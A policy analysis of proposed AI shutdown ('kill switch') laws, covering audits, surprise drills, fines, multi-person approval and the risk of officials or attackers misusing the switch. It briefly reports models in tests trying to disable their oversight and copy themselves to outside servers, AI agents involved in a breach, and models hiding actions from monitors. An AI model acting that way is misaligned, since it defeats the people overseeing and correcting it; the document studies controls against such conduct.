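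AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the same year, concerns the auditors. It would require them to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. The bill sets standards for auditors' conduct but leaves other laws to decide what they examine, so it contains no shutdown test either. SB 315 in Illinois also addresses AI audits.

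The White House Accord provides for an external auditor, but the terms that the Associated Press and Forbes reported don't include a shutdown test. An auditor could approve a company's internal controls without asking anyone to stop a model.

California's vetoed SB 1047 was the bill that came closest to requiring a test of the shutdown capability. It would have required an annual outside audit of a developer's compliance with the bill's safety duties, including the "full shutdown" duty. The auditor would have had to consider the switch, but might have been able to do so just by reading the company's procedures.

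The effect of any audit law depends largely on the standard the auditor applies. If the auditor only checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, the audit will cover the shutdown capability only if the framework promises one, and Perez found no leading framework that does. A developer could therefore pass the audit without having a working switch.

The Kill Switch Act, a draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, would have officials verify compliance only after an order, but one of its clauses could encourage companies to hold drills. Under that clause, a breach caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company could run a drill, find that the shutdown misses a third of its servers, and fix the problem in that time without having broken the law. But a company that never holds a drill may never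 discover the defect, in which case the 30 days never begin. The clause would work much better if companies were also required to test for defects.

In Britain, Alex Sobel's proposed clause did include that duty. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that it had the support of Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter rules. The text that the UK Parliament published would make it an offence to skip the regular emergency exercises. The duty would fall on the data centre's operator. The operator could practise cutting power to a room of servers but might not control the software that moves a model's users to another site, so the AI company would need to take part in the exercise too.

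### Documents, witnesses and surprise drills

An auditor can examine a shutdown capability in three main ways.

| Method | What the auditor does | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Reads procedures, server lists and records of past drills | Missing procedures and jobs that nobody has | Any difference between the documents and the servers |
| Witnessed drill | Watches staff stop the model on an agreed date | Slow steps, missing permissions, forgotten partners | Problems that staff fix for the day, and copies they hide |
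| Unannounced drill | Sends an order through the real channel without warning | Unanswered phones, untrained staff, recent faults | Copies that the company always keeps hidden |

Document review takes little effort and is a reasonable place to start, because a shutdown procedure has to exist before anyone can time it. But Knight Capital would probably have passed a document review, since it had a compliance assessment, written procedures, regular reviews and a signed certificate.

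A witnessed drill is much better evidence than an unwitnessed one, but agreeing on the date in advance lets the company prepare. Suppose the company's shutdown capability is broken half the time, and its engineers always repair it the week before a drill. It will pass every scheduled drill. Four unannounced drills a year, each with an independent 50% chance of finding it broken, would have about a 94% chance of exposing the problem.

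An unannounced drill could disrupt a hospital if it came at a bad moment. The auditor and the operator could agree in advance on limits, for example that a drill will affect no more than 2% of users and never those that provide emergency care. Within those limits, the auditor would choose the time, the model and the region. The order should look like a real one, with the same sender and format, and staff should learn that it was a drill only after they have finished. An operator that can't tell a drill from an emergency has to treat them alike, so it can't cheat as Volkswagen's software did, by recognising the test.

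Even so, an unannounced drill covering 2% of users tests less than a full shutdown would. A reasonable programme might combine a yearly document review, a surprise partial drill each quarter, and a full witnessed shutdown whenever the operator retires a model. The quarterly drills alone would take more than seven years to support a claim of "at most 10%", so the operator should add its own monthly drills and let the auditor check a sample of the recordings.

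### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor can see

In most industries, companies pay their own auditors, which gives an auditor who wants next year's contract a reason to be lenient. AI evaluators can face similar pressure even when they take no fee, as METR acknowledged in its report on OpenAI.

The settlement with Knight suggests a workable compromise. Knight had to choose and pay an independent consultant, acceptable to the SEC's staff, to review its controls, including its incident response. The consultant had to send the report to Knight and the SEC at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for a softer version before the regulator saw it. Knight also had to give the consultant access to its files, records and employees.

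An AI law could use the same terms before anything has gone wrong. It could also have the regulator assign auditors from an approved list, so that companies don't choose their own, and replace them every few years. But few people know how to run a model across dozens of data centres, and most of them work for the companies or hope to. Barring auditors from joining a company for a year or two after auditing it would protect their independence but make it harder to recruit good ones.

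An independent auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show can still miss the forgotten copy. To look for it, the auditor needs a list of every cluster and cloud account, and some evidence the company didn't write. Cloud bills are useful because a partner serving Calder's model will usually charge for it or share the revenue. Purchase records for chips can reveal a cluster missing from the list, and signed statements from the servers' security chips can help confirm what the listed clusters have loaded. The auditor should also be able to speak privately to the engineers who answer alerts at night, who are likely to know which parts of the procedure nobody has tried.

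## Penalties, incentives and misuse of the switch

An auditor can establish that Calder's kill switch works, but Calder's managers still have to decide to use it. If obeying a shutdown order would cost more than defying it, they may keep the model running and contest the order later. A penalty large enough to make them comply also gives a lot of power to the officials who issue the orders. Those officials could misread the evidence or act for political reasons, and an attacker could impersonate them.

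### Fines, hearings and lawsuits

The U.S. House of Representatives draft sets two levels of fine. A company would face up to $2 million a day for breaking the ordinary rules, for example by failing to maintain a shutdown capability, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Those provisions require a company to confirm that it has carried out an order, but they don't explicitly require it to obey one. A court would almost certainly infer that duty, though Congress could make it explicit by adding one sentence.

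Both figures are maximums. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to weigh the gravity of the violation, the company's culpability, its record, its efforts to comply and whether it disclosed the violation voluntarily. That last factor gives Calder a reason to report a forgotten copy before an inspector finds it. But the Secretary could choose a fine far below the limit, or none. A U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, by contrast, sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day and bars companies from deploying an advanced system unless they comply with its rules.

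The Secretary couldn't impose a fine until the company had received reasonable notice and the chance of a hearing. This is fair, but the fine would probably arrive long after the emergency. For a faster remedy, the Secretary could refer the case to the Attorney General as soon as the Secretary believed a violation was about to occur. The Attorney General could then sue in federal court, where a judge could order the company to stop the model, possibly within a day. Defying the order would be contempt of court, which can lead to escalating fines or jail. The lawsuit is therefore a more serious threat than the fine, although neither the Secretary nor the Attorney General would have to pursue it.

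### A switch that breaks in an emergency

The clause that excuses a technical defect repaired within 30 days of its discovery covers the emergency provisions as well as the ordinary ones. Suppose that on 1 March the Secretary orders Calder to stop its model, and Calder's engineers discover that the shutdown command misses a third of the servers. They fix it on 30 March. Read literally, the clause means that Calder has committed no violation, although the model kept running on those servers for 29 days. This could save the company up to $580 million.

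The department could reply that a broken command doesn't prevent Calder from switching off the servers by hand or cutting their electricity. If Calder could have done either and chose not to, the violation resulted from its decision, not from the defect. This seems the better reading, because the emergency power would otherwise be nearly useless against a company with a badly maintained switch. But Calder could argue that cutting the electricity would have stopped other customers' work, and that might persuade a judge.

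The clause also gives Calder a strong reason to finish by day 30 but much less reason to finish by day 3. If Calder took 31 days, it would lose the excuse, and the Secretary could presumably fine it for every day since the order, or about $620 million. Congress could fix this by excusing only defects that a company finds and repairs before it receives an order, which would still give companies a reason to hold drills.

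### Whether disobedience pays

Suppose a very large AI company takes in $70 billion a year, or about $192 million a day. The table compares it with a company that only just meets the draft's revenue test.

| | $500 million a year | $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per day | $1.4 million | $192 million |
| Ordinary fine of $2 million a day | About 1.5 times daily revenue | About 1% of daily revenue |
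| Emergency fine of $20 million a day | About 15 times daily revenue | About 10% of daily revenue |
| Largest fine under the EU's AI Act | €15 million | $2.1 billion |

The emergency fine could bankrupt the smaller company within weeks. The larger company could ignore an order throughout a three-day attack and owe at most $60 million, which it would earn back in less than eight hours. The rival FRONTIER Act's penalty would be even lower, at $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

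The European Union's limit for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American fine would take 105 days to reach $2.1 billion. But the European limit depends on the previous year's turnover, which for a fast-growing company could be much lower than its current turnover. Another advantage of the American fine is that it keeps growing while the company disobeys.

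Revenue exaggerates what a company loses by obeying. An order may cover only one of its models, some customers will switch to another, and the company saves the cost of running the one it stops. Suppose that stopping the model would cost Calder $15 million a day in profit. Calder's managers would then compare this with the expected penalty:

expected penalty = probability of detection × fine

If officials were certain to catch Calder and impose the full $20 million a day, disobeying would lose the company $5 million a day. If they had only a 50% chance of catching it, the expected penalty would be $10 million a day, and the company could expect to gain $5 million a day by disobeying. Calder would break even at 75%. These percentages are the chance that officials ever discover the violation, because they could then fine Calder for every day it had kept the model running.

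Anyone with an account can check whether a public model has stopped, so the chance of detecting a violation is close to 100%. For a hidden copy that Calder runs for its own research, the chance might be 5%. To offset a gain of $15 million a day, the fine would then have to be $15 million ÷ 0.05, or $300 million a day. Raising the chance of detection from 5% to 50% would deter Calder as much as multiplying the fine by ten, and better inspections may be easier to get through Congress than enormous fines.

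Managers also worry about lawsuits, lost customers and resignations, which are not included in this calculation. But the fine should be large enough to deter a company that has no other reason to obey. Congress could set the maximum daily fine at $20 million or the model's average daily revenue, whichever is higher. Disobedience would then be unprofitable for a company of any size, if officials were likely to catch it.

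### Remedies other than fines

Lieu's draft would fine only companies, and an executive may be willing to spend $20 million a day of shareholders' money but not to go to prison. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would penalize individuals. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, people who recklessly breach certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others a 10-year ban from the AI industry.

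Personal liability may make an engineer too afraid of prosecution to admit forgetting a cloud partner. A shutdown law could avoid this by punishing people who knowingly defy an order or lie about compliance, while protecting those who report their own mistakes.

A cloud company can also cut off an operator that rents its servers. It has less reason than the operator to risk a large fine, although some cloud companies own shares in the operators they serve. No cloud company can cut off an operator that owns its data centres. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that under Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for federal AI charters, a chartered company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems running on it, but not both. Another company would then always be able to cut the operator off.

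Jayapal's plan would also let federal inspectors order emergency shutdowns and would require companies to renew their charters every ten years. A renewal date several years away wouldn't worry anyone during an attack, so the government would need the power to suspend a charter early. Lori Trahan's November outline for revising the FRONTIER Act proposes a more modest remedy, which would let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards.

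The government can also stop buying from a company, which matters most to companies that depend on public contracts. But this sanction is easy to misuse. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law that the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment.

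### Weak evidence and political motives

An official can misuse a shutdown power without meaning to. Suppose the department receives 100 reports a year of models out of control, and two describe real emergencies. If officials judge 90% of reports correctly, on average they will recognise 1.8 of the real emergencies and mistake about ten of the 98 harmless cases for emergencies. More than four in five of their shutdown orders would be wrong. A competitor could make this worse by planting false evidence.

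The draft sets no standard of proof, and the Secretary must consult two officials but doesn't need their agreement. This would matter less if most orders began with a small step, such as suspending one account, while officials checked the evidence.

A shutdown order can also be politically motivated. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the June restrictions exposed an enormous power over leading models with no coherent legal framework for using it. Lieu's bill would supply some of that framework, but its broad list of incidents would make selective enforcement easy. If every large operator has had a model hide something from a monitor, a Secretary could shut down only the operator whose chief executive had criticised the president.

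Failing to use the power could be political too. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. A Secretary who answers to him might be reluctant to sign a justified order against a company the President favours.

H.R. 9279, a Republican bill in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), would let people sue federal employees for First Amendment violations relating to the use or development of AI. Its sponsor introduced it on 11 June, the day before the order to Anthropic. The threat of a lawsuit could discourage a politically motivated shutdown, but it could also make an honest official hesitate during a real attack. Making the government pay instead of the employee would reduce that problem.

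### An attacker with the switch

Attackers would want to steal control of a switch that can stop every copy of a company's model with one command. A criminal could threaten to cut off thousands of hospitals and businesses unless the company paid a ransom. A foreign government could shut down the model that a power company's security team relies on, then attack the power company. Licence servers for chips would be similar targets. Lieu's draft requires companies to maintain the switch but does not specifically require them to secure it.

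The bill gives the government no direct access to the companies' servers, so someone who broke into the department's computers could send a false order but couldn't carry it out. The company's staff could check the order in a few minutes by calling a number they had agreed on in advance.

Inside the company, the usual protection against misuse is to require approval from more than one person. A proposal that Slashdot summarised in 2024 would similarly require several parties to approve risky AI training. For a shutdown, the company also has to be able to reach enough approvers at any hour.

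Suppose five employees hold keys to the switch. An attacker has an independent 2% chance of stealing each key, and the company has a 90% chance of reaching each employee.

| Rule | Chance that an attacker can use the switch | Chance that the company can |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 9.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Any three of the five | 0.008% | 99.1% |
| All five | Far below 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring three of the five looks like a good compromise. The calculation is too optimistic if one trick would fool several employees, or if they all keep their keys in the same password manager. A company could also let any one employee suspend a single account and require three only for a full shutdown.

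### Customers abroad

Foreign customers have reason to fear that an American switch could be used against them, since the June order was aimed at foreigners. In the Proton survey that Kelly describes, some respondents ranked losing access to services as a bigger risk than ransomware. Proton sells an alternative to American services, so its survey deserves some caution.

Lieu's draft would do little to reassure them, because only the company under an order could petition the Secretary. A hospital in Lyon that lost the model it used to read scans would have to rely on the American operator to petition. The draft also lets the Secretary order a company to suspend access for a "use pattern" that poses a risk. A Secretary might try to stretch this phrase to cover all traffic from one country.

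If enough foreign customers moved to open-weight models for this reason, the switch would reach less of the world's AI use. An agreement with allied governments could help, for example by promising their hospitals advance warning and the same exemptions that American hospitals get.

### The arguments over the Kill Switch Act

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, makes the most detailed case against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He argues that a mandate creates "a sort of false baseline of safety", because companies meet the government's minimum instead of competing to be safer.

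Knight Capital's signed certificate supports part of this argument, since the firm had treated compliance as listing its controls. Lieu's draft would be especially vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't require drills. But companies seem to compete little over shutdowns, because customers can't easily tell whose switch works, so a mandate would have little competition to weaken. Publishing drill results would address Thierer's worry better than having no minimum, because it would give companies something to compete on.

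Thierer also thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use the power quickly enough to solve such problems, and that officials are more likely to misuse it. The Hugging Face breach supports his point about speed, because OpenAI didn't know its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. A longer incident would give officials more time.

Reason's comparison with drones is weaker because Lieu's bill wouldn't require a company to get approval before releasing a model. The article blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry, and Thierer adds that drones can deliver blood in Africa but can't legally do so in America. Thierer is right that American law doesn't govern AI systems everywhere, but keeping a working switch would probably be a small cost for a company with $500 million in revenue from its model.

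In 2010, American lawmakers considered an "internet kill switch" for severe emergencies but abandoned it, partly over similar fears that it could threaten speech and create a single point of failure. Stopping one model is much narrower than shutting down the internet, and people can usually switch to another model. The danger to speech would grow if most people came to rely on two or three models for their news.

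The boldest claim against the switch is the title of a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). The article dismisses as science fiction a scenario in which a rogue AI disables air traffic control and locks out its human controllers. A shutdown could indeed cause a disaster if air traffic controllers depended on the model and had no fallback. This is a good reason to require fallbacks, and it also suggests that controllers shouldn't depend on a model that nobody can safely turn off.

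Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the switch, argues in a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office that it would help the industry because developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. If he is right, companies should want to build switches even without a law. A law is still useful because a company that skimps on its switch doesn't bear all the harm its agents do to the hospitals and ports they break into.

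The simplest argument for the bill, made by Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, is that no law currently guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their own systems. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, adds that models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Connor Leahy of ControlAI supports the bill but thinks the risk of human extinction requires more than a switch.

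The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. But a voter could want every company to have a switch without trusting the Secretary of Homeland Security to order its use. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains dangerously unclear who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. Lieu's draft names the official but doesn't define "shut down", and its list of incidents ranges from mass death to a single hidden action.

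### Appeals, courts and reports to Congress

The draft's main protection against an excessive order is that the action must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. This leaves out the harm the shutdown itself would do. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the draft doesn't repeat that duty for individual orders. An order could therefore be proportionate to a serious cyberattack and still close emergency rooms. Congress should require the Secretary to weigh both the incident and the harm from the shutdown when issuing an order.

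A company must obey an order while the Secretary reconsiders it. If the review took the full week the draft allows, a wrongful order would cost Calder $105 million in profit. The draft doesn't provide for compensation, whereas Alex Sobel's British clause would have let the High Court award it. Compensation would make officials more careful, though perhaps too careful if their own department had to pay it.

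The federal appeals court in Washington offers a more independent review. Appeals courts can usually suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, and the draft doesn't appear to remove that power. A company with strong evidence could ask for emergency relief within days. But judges often defer to the government on national security, and some of the evidence might be secret. Disobeying the order during the case would be risky, since 60 days of defiance could cost up to $1.2 billion if the company lost.

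The Secretary would also have to report each order to Congress, naming the company and stating the determination behind the order and the actions it required. The draft sets no deadline for this report and doesn't specifically require it to include the underlying evidence. The report would be a poor check on favouritism because Congress wouldn't automatically learn of incidents in which the Secretary chose not to act. A quarterly list of all reported incidents, confidential where necessary, would let members compare how the department treated different companies.

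Requiring the Commerce Secretary or the Director of National Intelligence to agree, not just advise, would help catch mistakes. It would do less to prevent political misuse, because all three officials serve the same president. A better safeguard would be to let the Secretary stop a model immediately but have the order expire after 72 hours unless a judge extended it. The government could then keep the model off during a real attack while it gathered evidence, but it would need to convince a judge to keep a politically motivated order in place.
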